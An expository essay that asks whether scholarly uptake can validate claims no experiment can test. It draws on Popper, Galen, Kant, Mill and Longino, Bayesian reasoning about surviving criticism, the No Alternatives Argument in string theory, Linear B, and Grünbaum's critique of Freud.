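# Can wide acceptance show that a claim is true when no experiment can test it?

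## What does it mean to validate a claim by uptake?

Scholars in philosophy, law and literary studies make many claims that no experiment could refute. Such a claim gains standing as colleagues endorse it, cite it, criticize it without refuting it, and build on it. *Uptake* means everything a scholarly community does with a claim after someone makes it. To *validate* a claim is to give good reason to believe it, and a claim can become popular or useful without being validated. Whether uptake can validate a claim is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things together and from one another.

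The natural sciences have two checks that these fields mostly lack. *Falsification* is refuting a claim with an observation or experimental result that the claim rules out. *Replication* is repeating a study, with the same or new material, to see whether its result holds. A philosopher who doubts a colleague's definition can't rerun an experiment to check it, as a chemist could with a doubtful result.

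### Falsification and the claims beyond it

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsification famous. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) recalled that he had been occupied since 1919 with the problem of what makes a theory scientific. His model was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should seem to shift slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare the distances on the two plates. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by the risk, because a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory. He thought the psychologies of Freud and Adler ran no such risk, since they could be made to fit any behaviour. He concluded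 that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out the simple logic of falsification. No number of favourable cases proves a law of the form "all As are X", because the next A may be different, but one A that is not X refutes it. The law of the conservation of energy, for instance, implies that there are no perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it. In practice, an apparent counter-example may come from a faulty instrument or a biased observer, so researchers have to decide whether to accept the observation. Popper held that every test ends in such a decision, which he compared to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow rules and consider evidence before agreeing to accept a statement of fact, yet the statement "need not be true merely because the jury has accepted it". Agreement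 therefore plays a part even in falsification, but the researchers agree on a particular observation, and Popper required that others be able to test that observation too.

Popper's criterion separates science from everything else. He said outright that he had not been asking when a theory is true or acceptable, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some things of considerable importance. A claim that fails his test may still be right, but its defenders need some other kind of support for it.

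Experiments cannot test some claims, for different reasons. Some of these claims concern concepts. Most philosophers now hold that knowledge is more than justified true belief. A person who happens to read the right time off a broken watch has a true belief, and arguably a justified one, but does not know the time. No experiment could settle what else knowledge requires, because the dispute is over what to count as knowledge. Other claims concern norms. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to "keep and bear Arms", and lawyers and historians dispute whether "bear arms" meant carrying weapons for purposes that include self-defence, or serving in a militia. Still others concern the meaning of a work of art. The speaker of William Blake's poem "The Tyger" (1794) asks who could have made so fearful an animal, and critics disagree about whether the tiger is evil or holy.

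Historical claims are hard to test for a different reason. A newly found letter can refute a claim about who gave an order, so the claim is falsifiable in principle. But nobody can repeat the event, and if the archive has burned, there may be no evidence left to check.

### Five kinds of uptake

Uptake has at least five forms. Colleagues *endorse* a claim when they say that it is right, and *cite* it when they mention it in their own work. A claim *survives criticism* when competent people have tried to refute it and failed. Scholars *reuse* it when they employ it as a premise or a tool, and it *enters the textbooks* when teachers present it to students. These forms often occur together. People who measure uptake usually count citations, because a computer can count them, but a citation count does not directly measure the other forms.

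A claim can be widely taken up without being accepted. Citation is the clearest case, since a paper may collect hundreds of citations from authors who want a standard example of a mistake. This has complicated attempts to detect agreement automatically. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes an algorithm by Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman that looks for clusters in the citation network of scientific papers, on the assumption that a citation is more likely to signal agreement than disagreement. Critics replied that different clusters appear when approving citations are separated from disapproving ones, which Shwed and Bearman contested. If the critics are right, someone has to read the papers and judge the tone of each citation, which is the work the algorithm was supposed to save.

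People can also reuse a claim without believing it. Eighteenth-century scientists explained heat as an invisible fluid, caloric. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out that some of them thought the fluid was real and others regarded it only as a convenient device, but both groups reasoned with it. He draws on a distinction between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted in one's reasoning. People can accept a claim because it suits their purposes, but they cannot normally come to believe it for that reason.

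A claim can fail under criticism and stay in the textbooks. Physicists regard Newton's mechanics as, strictly speaking, false, and Einstein's general relativity has superseded it. Universities still teach Newton's mechanics, and engineers still use it for bridges and satellites, because the two theories give the same descriptions of things that move slowly compared with light. In philosophy, an argument can also survive criticism without being widely accepted. Philosophers have tried for centuries to refute the argument that nobody can rule out being a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, or earlier versions of it. The argument has survived, but very few philosophers endorse its conclusion that we know nothing about the world around us.

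Finally, scholars can endorse a claim that no one has scrutinized. Miller reports an argument by the philosopher John Beatty that agreement on a theory need not mean that anyone has tested it rigorously; it may mean only that researchers trust one another's results. Agreement of this kind does not show that the claim has survived criticism. It also differs from replication, because a scholar who endorses a claim on a colleague's word adds a supporter but produces no new result that could contradict the old one.

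When endorsement spreads widely enough it becomes *consensus*, meaning very wide, though not always complete, agreement among the competent members of a field. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker uses the word more strictly, for agreement among experts without any dissent. Miller replies that by this standard science may never have had a consensus. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, but the rest teach the link as fact and base research and treatment on it, and it would be odd to say that the field has not reached a consensus.

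A group can also reach consensus without its members agreeing privately. On the account that Miller adopts from Margaret Gilbert, the members jointly commit to letting a claim stand as the group's position, and they defend it in public whatever each of them privately thinks. He cites a 1956 report of the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe doses and hid the disagreement, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. Readers would therefore have been wrong to treat the report as a tally of independent judgements.

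### Acceptance as evidence and acceptance as ground

A claim can be true, justified, credible or useful, and these are easy to confuse. A claim is *true* if it matches the facts. A person is *justified* in believing it if they have good reason to. It is *credible* to an audience to the extent that they find it trustworthy, which may owe more to the author's reputation than to the argument. It is *useful* if it helps people do something. Newton's mechanics is useful but strictly false, though close to the truth over a very wide range of conditions. A lucky guess is true but unjustified. A careful jury that convicts an innocent person on strong but misleading evidence may be justified but wrong.

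Uptake has some connection with credibility and usefulness. People will usually trust a claim that everyone endorses, and a claim that everyone reuses is presumably good for something. Uptake's connection with truth is harder to explain, and there are two quite different views of what it could be.

On the first, *acceptance as evidence*, agreement makes a claim more likely to be true but does not make it true. Historians agree that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and their agreement is an excellent reason for anyone who has not studied the sources to believe it. But the date is correct because the battle happened in that year, and it would still be correct if every historian became convinced tomorrow that the year was 1067.

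On the second, *acceptance as ground*, agreement is part of what makes a claim true or valid. A banknote is money because people accept it as money. If everyone permanently stopped accepting a certain kind of note as payment, those notes would no longer be money, so people would not be making a mistake about them.

Asking what would follow if everybody changed their minds is a fair first test of whether acceptance is evidence for a claim or the ground of its truth. If it is evidence, one has to check how people came to agree, and above all whether they did so with some *independence*, by separate routes rather than by copying one another or sharing a bias. If ten historians all took a date from one chronicle, their agreement adds little to the evidence of the chronicle itself. Copying doesn't undermine a claim when acceptance is the ground. Banknotes are still real money even though each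 shopkeeper takes them because other shopkeepers do.

Acceptance can make a claim true or be evidence that it is true, and confusing the two produces absurdities. Miller recalls the "Pi Bill" of 1897, by which the Indiana House of Representatives redefined pi by majority vote. Legislators can set a speed limit by voting, but they can't change the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Often, though, a single act of acceptance makes one claim true and is evidence for another. In Popper's jury example, the verdict makes it true that the defendant is convicted, but it is only evidence, sometimes poor evidence, that the defendant committed the crime.

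The meaning of "bear arms" also raises two separate questions. One is what the phrase meant to readers when the amendment was adopted in 1791, which is a matter of history, so scholars' agreement can be evidence for an answer. The other is what rule binds American courts today, which depends partly on what those courts have accepted. Most philosophers would treat their colleagues' agreement about whether knowledge is justified true belief as evidence at best, but anyone who takes the question to be about the English word "know" has to allow that speakers' shared habits help determine the answer. Critics of "The Tyger" disagree even about whether there is a fact about the tiger that their agreement could be evidence of.

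### An old complaint

If agreement is a sign of knowledge, then lasting disagreement seems to be a sign that knowledge is lacking. Miller traces this complaint about philosophers to Galen, a second-century Greek physician, and to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century.

Galen's version is milder than Miller's summary of it, which says that the philosophers' quarrels mean they have no knowledge. In the passage Miller cites, from *On the Passions and Errors of the Soul*, Galen recalls his father, an architect fond of mathematics, saying that Galen's teachers had no need to disagree with one another, since the old teachers of geometry and arithmetic had not. Galen makes a stronger case later in the treatise, where he says geometers are as certain of Euclid's theorems as most people are that two and two make four, and takes the large number of philosophical sects as a sign that some charlatans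 are winning disciples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galen* (2016), the contradictions among the sects nearly made him a sceptic in his youth, but the certainty of mathematics saved him from it. He liked the example of a sundial. If the maker has worked out the lines correctly, the sun touches the first at daybreak and the last at sunset, so no one has to take the maker's word for it.

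Galen blamed philosophers' vanity, ambition and lack of practice in proof, but did not conclude that they could never know anything. He argued that false doctrines must closely resemble true ones, or the experts and ordinary people who had examined them for so long would have found them out. If so, a falsehood can withstand generations of scrutiny, which is a reason not to put too much trust in a claim just because it has survived criticism. Galen relied on agreement himself. His proof that the ruling part of the soul is in the brain starts by defining that part as the source of perception and voluntary motion. The encyclopedia notes that his only explicit ground for this definition is that everyone accepts it, including his opponents.

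Kant treated lasting agreement as a test of whether metaphysics is a science. In *Kant's Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (English edition of 1912), he asked why metaphysics, if it is a science, cannot obtain "universal and permanent recognition" as other sciences do. By metaphysics he meant the attempt to know, by reason alone, about things beyond all experience, such as whether the world had a beginning. He argued in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, second edition 1787) that its disputes never end because its principles go beyond the limits of experience, so no empirical test can reach them. He compared metaphysics to a battleground on which nobody had ever won and kept an inch of territory. He wrote that an inquiry is "merely random groping" when its participants cannot agree even on a common procedure.

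The complaint has force against a field as a whole. Sects that contradict one another cannot all be right, and the sceptics of Galen's day added that they may all be wrong, so an outsider has no good reason to pick one and trust it. But an individual philosopher may still know the answer, since one of the quarrelling parties may have a sound argument that the others have failed to appreciate. And even if shared knowledge always brought agreement, agreement could still arise without knowledge. John Stuart Mill, whom Miller places on the other side of the question, thought that people need dissenters to correct their views when wrong and to justify them when right, which makes an unchallenged consensus a reason for some suspicion.

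Kant trusted agreement among the learned more than popular agreement. He dismissed philosophers who answered David Hume by appealing to common sense, because he thought they were only appealing to the opinion of the multitude. His example of a field on the secure path was logic. He thought it had neither had to retrace a step nor been able to advance one since Aristotle, so he took it for a "closed and completed body of doctrine". In 1879, less than a century after Kant wrote this, Gottlob Frege published a system of logic that could handle far more inferences than Aristotle's, and the logic students learn today descends from it.

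## How can a claim be tested when no experiment can refute it?

Frege went on to a larger project, deriving arithmetic from logic alone. In 1902, as the second volume of this work was going to press, Bertrand Russell refuted the system without any observation, by showing in a letter to Frege that one of its axioms led to a contradiction. The axiom allowed for a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and such a class would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Frege conceded the point within days.

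Few philosophical theories can be refuted conclusively. A determinist can usually repair a contradiction that a critic finds, and no observation can settle whether determinism is true. Critics need another way to evaluate such a theory.

### Popper on irrefutable theories

Popper took up this problem in "On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics", an essay in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He listed five philosophical theories that he thought were both false and irrefutable. They included determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, and idealism, which he shortened to "the world is my dream". He pointed out that irrefutability is no sign of truth, because determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable and cannot both be true. Some claims are irrefutable only because of their form. Nobody can refute the claim that some Latin formula, pronounced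 in the proper ritual manner, cures all diseases, since nobody can try every formula in every pronunciation. It is still much more reasonable to think that no such formula exists, given everything else we know about disease.

His answer was that a theory, scientific or philosophical, is an attempt to solve a problem, and that critics can ask whether it solves the problem or only shifts it, and whether it does better than its rivals. They can also ask whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it contradicts other theories that philosophers need for other problems.

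Popper applied this to Kant's determinism. Kant held that anyone who knew enough about a person's mind, body and surroundings could predict that person's conduct as surely as an eclipse. A failed prediction does not refute this, because a determinist can always answer that the predictor did not know enough. The claim has the same form as the one about the Latin formula: there *exists* a description of the person's present state from which, given the laws of nature, the conduct follows. Popper saw little use in demanding that Kant produce the description, and asked instead what had led him to determinism. Kant believed that people, as moral beings, are free, and he never reconciled this with determinism to his own satisfaction. He accepted determinism about the observable world only because he thought it followed from Newton's theory, which he took to be certainly true. So a critic can ask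 whether it does follow. Popper had no doubt that Kant would have given up determinism if shown a clear proof that it does not, though logic would not have compelled him to.

This kind of criticism removes a reason for holding a theory but does not show that the theory is false, so a determinist with some other reason can still hold the view. Popper treats idealism similarly. Hume reluctantly arrived at idealism by assuming that all knowledge reduces to sense impressions and the associations among them. A critic can reply that this is a poor account of how people learn, and that better accounts do not lead to idealism.

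Botha (1986), in *"Bewitching" or Confusing Metaphysics?*, objects that critics need criteria, and that anyone who criticizes one philosophical theory already relies on another. This is a difficulty in Hume's case, because an idealist may reject the rival account of learning too. The difficulty is much smaller in Kant's case, where the critic uses Kant's own premises and asks only what follows from them.

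Some theories are also untestable only for a time. Ribeiro (2014), in *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and Its Problems*, notes that Popper classed ancient atomism as metaphysics because nobody could test it, and that he expected some metaphysical ideas to become testable as science grew. Atomism became testable early in the twentieth century, when Jean Perrin measured the jittering of tiny grains in water. Ribeiro reads Popper as objecting to any doctrine whose supporters shield it from criticism, not to untestable ideas as such.

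### Tests that need no experiment

Much of philosophers' criticism of one another takes one of five forms. The first is to show that a theory is *inconsistent*, as Russell did in his letter. Scientists use this test too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper made checking internal consistency the first of four steps in testing a scientific theory. A theory that contradicts itself can't be true as it stands, although its supporters may be able to fix it.

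A second test is the *counterexample*. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the view that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has borrowed. If a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad, and asks for it back, returning it would not be just, so the definition fails. The broken watch is also a counterexample, to the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

Critics can also check whether a claim leads to a *regress*. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that to act intelligently, people must first think about the right way to act. People can also think more or less intelligently, so by the same rule they would have to think about how to think, and so on without end, and could never begin to act.

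A theory may instead *conflict with beliefs that have better support*. G. E. Moore argued that if Hume's principles were true, he could not know that the pencil in his hand existed. He did know it, so he concluded that at least one of the principles was false. Finally, a theory may have a *simpler rival*. Russell observed that the world might have sprung into being five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. No evidence rules this out, but the ordinary view explains the fossils and memories by the past that produced them, whereas Russell's hypothesis leaves each of them unexplained.

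These tests differ in how easily a defender can resist them. Inconsistency and regress are problems for anyone who accepts the theory's premises. A counterexample works only on people who share the critic's judgement of the case, and a stubborn theorist can say that justice does require returning the weapon. An idealist can reverse Moore's argument and conclude that Moore did not know about the pencil. Philosophers disagree about how to measure simplicity and about why it should be a guide to truth.

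### Keeping a claim open to attack

These tests help only if somebody is free to apply them and wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1868 that individuals cannot hope to attain the ultimate philosophy and can only seek it "for the community of philosophers". Mill had already given an argument for why other people matter so much.

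Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can correct their mistakes, but only through experience and discussion. Someone who has silenced objectors has no way to discover a mistake, so we are justified in relying on a belief only if others have been free to contradict it. The only protection for our best-supported beliefs, he wrote, is "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought people could not be so sure even of Newton's physics, which Einstein later revised, if they were forbidden to question it.

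Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity, and assuming it is true in order to prevent its refutation. But the opportunity to refute an opinion gives it little support if nobody tries. Mill therefore insisted that people hear objections from those who really believe them and will press them as hard as they can.

The philosopher Helen Longino has tried to say what a community needs for criticism to be effective. She rejects an assumption that she finds on both sides of the debate about science, that a practice cannot be both rational and social. In 1990 she proposed four conditions:

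1. There are public venues, such as journals and conferences, where people can publish criticism.
2. The community responds to criticism, by producing new evidence or arguments or by changing its views. Longino calls this *uptake*, a narrower use of the word than the one that covers everything a community does with a claim.
3. Critics and defenders share some public standards to which both can appeal.
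4. Intellectual authority is equal enough that nobody wins an argument merely by rank or numbers, though differences in competence still count.

One of her examples shows why she cares who the critics are. Some anthropologists thought the chipped stones of early humans were hunting tools, and traced human evolution to the habits of male hunters. Others started from women's gathering, and saw the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit either account, and people who all took hunting for granted were unlikely to notice that they were making an assumption.

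Hicks argues in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* that if a community needs critics with different assumptions, Longino's account seems to require it to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, even Nazi ones. The usual answer is that such people fail her second condition because they do not respond to criticism. Hicks thinks this answer misses what is wrong with Nazis, and holds that their odious moral views are sufficient grounds to marginalize them. This is a moral reason, so it leaves open whether criticism is less thorough without them.

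### How much survival is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a claim gains by surviving criticism. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 0.20 chance of being true before anyone has attacked it. Critics occasionally talk a field out of a true claim, so let the chance that a true claim survives be 0.95. Everything then turns on how often a false claim would survive. With good critics it might be 30% of the time. The probability that the claim is true, given that it survived, is then

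(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.44.

If the critics are poor or polite, a false claim might survive 85% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.19 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.22. Survival barely raises the claim's probability here, whereas it more than doubles it in the first case. A claim that nobody has read will survive whether it is true or false, so its probability stays at 0.20.

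Further rounds of criticism help if they bring new objections. A second round as searching as the first, and independent of it, would raise the figure from 0.44 to about 0.71. If the second critics only repeat the first, it stays at 0.44. It would take about ten independent rounds of the weaker kind of criticism to raise the figure as much as one round of the stronger kind. A long history of debate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the debaters were unlikely to find a mistake. Galen remarked that false doctrines closely resemble true ones, which is a reason to fear that debaters have often been unlikely to find one.

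Longino's conditions fit this calculation well, since a false claim survives more easily when any one of them fails. If a field has no venues for criticism, objections never appear in print. If no one responds to criticism, even a sound refutation is published and ignored, and the claim seems to have survived when it has not. These effects are hard to quantify for a real field, because measuring how often philosophers miss a false claim requires some other way of knowing which claims are false.

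Popper would have rejected the calculation. He argued that every universal theory has a probability of zero, and that we can only say how well it has stood up to severe tests. But his emphasis on severity leads to much the same advice, which is to ignore a claim's survival unless its critics had a good chance of succeeding.

### The no alternatives argument

Supporters of a theory sometimes point out that nobody has found an alternative to it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this failure can count as evidence for a scientific theory, although in criminal courts the lack of another suspect is not usually enough to convict.

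They consider a theory for which scientists have long sought an alternative without finding one. To count as an alternative, another theory must meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and predict a different result for some future experiment. Nobody knows how many alternatives exist, since some may be waiting for somebody to think of them. The conclusion concerns whether the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The proof needs five assumptions:

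1. For anyone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would carry no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities, is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. The search is no more likely to fail if there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail if the problem is harder.
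4. The theory is no more likely to be adequate if there are more alternatives.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller number makes the theory more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes the search more likely to fail.

It follows that the failure raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof shows that the probability of adequacy and failure together exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

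½ Σ d(j) y(i) y(k) [t(i) − t(k)] [f(i,j) − f(k,j)].

Here y(i) is the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, t(i) is the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, d(j) is the probability that the problem has difficulty j, and f(i,j) is the probability that the search fails given i alternatives and difficulty j. The sum runs over all values of i, j and k. The two brackets never have opposite signs, because having fewer alternatives never lowers the probability that the theory is adequate or the probability that the search fails. The fifth assumption guarantees that at least one term is above zero. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they are not certain of it.

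Dawid had string theory in mind, the proposal that elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Physicists hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. It still had no empirical confirmation when *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) appeared, yet many of its experts have trusted it for decades, partly because they see no other way to unify the forces. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) defends this trust up to a point. He argues that such reasoning can make a theory substantially more probable, but says that it has never been conclusive in any science and that only experiments can be expected to establish a theory in physics.

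The theorem alone does not show even that. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search may mean only that the problem is too hard. As an invented example, suppose a physicist thinks there is a 5% chance that no alternatives exist and a 95% chance that there are several. The theory has a 0.9 chance of being adequate in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. If there are several alternatives, the search fails 20% of the time on a manageable problem and 90% of the time on a very hard one. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate only from 0.24 to 0.26, but it raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 0.50 to 0.79. If the physicist had begun with a 50% chance that no alternatives exist, the probability that the theory is adequate would rise more, from 0.55 to 0.65.

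Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, concludes that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support, and that only implausible starting probabilities would make it significant. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. In the invented example, they disagree about whether the starting probability should be closer to 5% or 50%.

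Dawid's case for the higher figure rests on the field's track record. If experiments have often confirmed theories that particle physicists trusted for lack of alternatives, then alternatives are probably scarce in that field. Physicists' mere inability to find alternatives would not explain these successes. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. Physicists were nearly unanimous in trusting it before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, although they had no such confidence in any particular version of it. Dawid also gives weight to unexpected explanations, where a theory solves problems it was not designed to solve, and he thinks string theory needs all three arguments together.

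A few successes are not enough to establish a track record, however. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, says that one would also have to count the failures, and show that the lack of alternatives was the main reason for trusting each theory. At least one major failure involves Newton's mechanics. For two centuries nobody found a serious rival to it, and Kant and many others took it for certain, but Einstein eventually found one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists regularly fail to think of the theories that later replace their own. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, argues that this problem of unconceived alternatives is a deep one.

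In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) doubts that string theory lacks alternatives. He observes that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival approach that he helped to create, also call their theory the only game in town. String theorists can answer that loop quantum gravity does not try to unify the forces, but then their argument assumes that a good theory must. Dawid and colleagues let the scientific community decide what counts as a distinct theory, which is awkward when that community's confidence is what needs checking. Rovelli adds that string theorists predicted things that nobody has found, including low-energy supersymmetric particles. By Bayes' rule, these failures should lower confidence in string theory, even if they do not refute it.

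Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, disputes the fourth assumption, that the probability of a theory depends on how many rivals it has. Scientists do not draw theories at random like lottery tickets, and an empiricist who thinks that only observations can support a theory has no reason to grant the assumption. The paper also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background belief. Ruling out one of those five makes the background belief less likely, and van Basshuysen takes this as a further reason to lower the probability of the other four. But this counts the elimination twice. The background belief loses probability only because one hypothesis has gone, and ordinary updating, which raises each of the nine survivors to one ninth, already allows for that. The general objection is stronger than the example,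 because the discovery that eliminated a theory's rivals may also have damaged the theory itself, so it matters how the rivals were eliminated.

Oriti worries mainly that if scientists trust a theory because it has no rivals, fewer of them will look for one, and the continuing lack of rivals will then look like further support. He wants physicists to develop more rival theories and to use non-experimental tests to challenge their trust in a theory. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, answers that his approach encourages scientists to pursue alternatives rather than suppress them. The logic of this answer seems right, because a failed search is informative only if people have searched hard. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, similarly argues that the chance that a theory has undiscovered rivals depends on social and historical facts, including how scientists organize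 their communities. Physicists may still not fund or hire people to look for rivals.

Dawid and colleagues briefly consider using the argument in philosophy, where a theory often owes its reputation to the belief that nobody has found another consistent answer. They think it could work in principle. But philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can estimate how much the argument would support them. Another problem is that Dawid and colleagues count two theories that make exactly the same predictions as one theory. They need some such rule, because otherwise anyone could create endless rivals by adding meaningless variables. But if Popper was right that determinism and indeterminism are both compatible with every possible experience, the rule counts them as one theory, so neither is an alternative to the other.

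## Does a claim gain support when later scholars build on it?

Philosophical theories have no record of experimental success, but scholars have long used many claims in the humanities in their work. In 1952 the architect Michael Ventris proposed that Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, recorded an early form of Greek, and he assigned sounds to most of its common signs. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried these sounds on a tablet that Ventris had not seen. Beside a drawing of a tripod cauldron, the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*. Beside drawings of smaller vessels, they gave Greek words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles", which matched the number of handles on each vessel. If Ventris had been wrong, the signs would almost certainly have produced nonsense.

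Later work *puts a claim at risk* if the work would probably fail were the claim false. But people also reuse ideas without any such risk. A writer who borrows only a vocabulary, or a way of framing a subject, can succeed whether or not the original claim is true. For example, we still call a gloomy person melancholic, although nobody now believes in the black bile the word refers to. The word would be just as useful if ancient physicians had been right about black bile, so its survival is not evidence for or against their theory.

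As with surviving criticism, successful later work supports a claim only if that work was more likely to succeed if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim has a 0.20 chance of being true, and a piece of later work would succeed 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Success raises the claim's probability to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. If the work would succeed 90% of the time in both cases, the probability stays at 0.20, even after a hundred more such successes. The published record may also make a claim look better supported than it is, because scholars who try an idea and get nowhere often drop it without writing about the attempt.

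### Freud in the clinic and in criticism

Sigmund Freud held that neuroses come from *repression*, the mind's way of keeping unacceptable wishes out of consciousness, and that patients recover by gaining insight into what they have repressed. Literary critics have used his concepts widely. Freud began this himself in *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), where he proposed that Hamlet cannot bring himself to kill his uncle because the uncle has acted on Hamlet's own childhood wish to get rid of his father and take his place with his mother. Freud's follower Ernest Jones expanded this reading into a book in 1949. In *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973), Harold Bloom described poets as struggling with their great predecessors as sons do with fathers. Peter Brooks, in *Reading for the Plot* (1984), used Freud's idea of a drive towards death to describe how a plot moves towards its ending while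 delaying it.

These critics depend on Freud to different degrees. Brooks's argument depends on stories delaying their endings, which they would do even if no living thing had a death drive. Bloom's depends on poets feeling anxious about their predecessors, whatever boys feel about their mothers. Jones does use Freud's claim as a premise, since if children have no Oedipal wishes, there is little reason to find one behind Hamlet's delay. But his reading doesn't test that premise, because Hamlet is a fictional character and no new fact about his childhood can turn up to contradict Jones. Later work can depend on a claim without supporting it, if the work could not reveal a mistake in the claim.

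Freud tried to draw evidence from literature. He argued that *Oedipus Rex*, in which a man learns that he has killed his father and married his mother, still grips modern audiences because, as children, they wished to do the same. But a story about a man who hunts a murderer and finds that he is the murderer might grip audiences whatever they wished for in childhood.

The main support for the theory therefore had to come from patients, and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that they did not provide it. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1985) argued that Freud's reasoning would be flawed even if his clinical observations were sound, and that the observations were themselves suspect because patients may produce the memories and associations their analyst expects. Freud had answered this worry in 1917 by saying that treatment works only if the ideas the analyst offers "tally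 with what is real" in the patient. Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument and identified two premises in it, that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis and that no patient recovers lastingly without that insight. If both are true, a lasting recovery shows that the analyst's interpretations were right.

They can't both be true if some neurotic patients recover lastingly without treatment, or with therapies that ignore repression, and Grünbaum pointed to evidence that some do. According to *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, the classic charge against Freud is that the therapy's successes can be explained without repression or insight. If so, cures, like the word "melancholic", would occur whether the theory was true or false. Without the Tally Argument, Freud also has no general answer to the worry about suggestion,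 so a patient's agreement with the analyst adds little independent evidence.

Grünbaum, unlike Popper, thought Freud's theory could be tested. Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire, and Grünbaum proposed testing this outside the clinic by checking whether paranoia becomes rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens, since fewer people should then repress such desires. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he noted that Richard Wollheim, a philosopher sympathetic to Freud, had hoped someone would eventually devise such tests. Grünbaum took this as an admission that the support was still missing.

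Psychoanalysts and their sympathizers replied to Grünbaum in several ways. *Adolf Grünbaum*, an article in the online psychoanalysis encyclopedia No Subject, reports that E. R. Wallace found serious shortcomings in Grünbaum's treatment of suggestion. It also reports that Holt thought the book exaggerated some of the problems, though he considered it the most substantial indictment yet of Freud as a scientist. A more radical defence, taken by Jürgen Habermas and Paul Ricoeur, is to read psychoanalysis as an interpretation of meanings instead of a science of causes. Eagle's *A. Grünbaum's The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* notes that the book's introduction, about a third of its length, assesses this approach. Grünbaum objected that a symptom may resemble an earlier experience in its theme without the experience having caused it. This objection is a bigger problem for analysts than for literary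 critics. Brooks can point out a pattern in a novel without saying what caused it, but an analyst who gives up claims about causes can no longer say why the patient is ill or why the treatment should help.

So the critics' reuse of Freud's concepts showed that they help people notice and describe patterns in literature, but it gave the critics no reason to believe that repression causes neurosis.

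### Why theories spread

In *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Murray Davis (1971) argued that theories like Freud's succeed because they deny something their audience takes for granted. He looked at a large number of social theories in wide circulation and found that all of them fitted the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Freud claimed that dreams, jokes, slips of the tongue and the behaviour of children and crowds, which his readers thought unrelated, all expressed the same instinctual drives. Émile Durkheim claimed that suicide, which seemed to be an individual matter, was more crucially a social process. When a theory merely confirms what people believe, they call it obvious and ignore it. Davis concluded that a theory's truth has very little to do with its impact, since people can still find a theory interesting after someone has refuted it.

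His evidence is too thin for so strong a conclusion, because he examined only theories that had succeeded. Many forgotten theories must also have denied common assumptions, and without counting them we can't tell how much this helped, or whether true theories did better than false ones. But even a weak preference for surprise is a reason for caution. A theory that contradicts a well-supported belief starts with a lower probability than one that agrees with it, so scholars who favour surprising theories will tend to pick claims that need more evidence than usual. In experimental fields, researchers can look for this effect by comparing citation counts with replication results.

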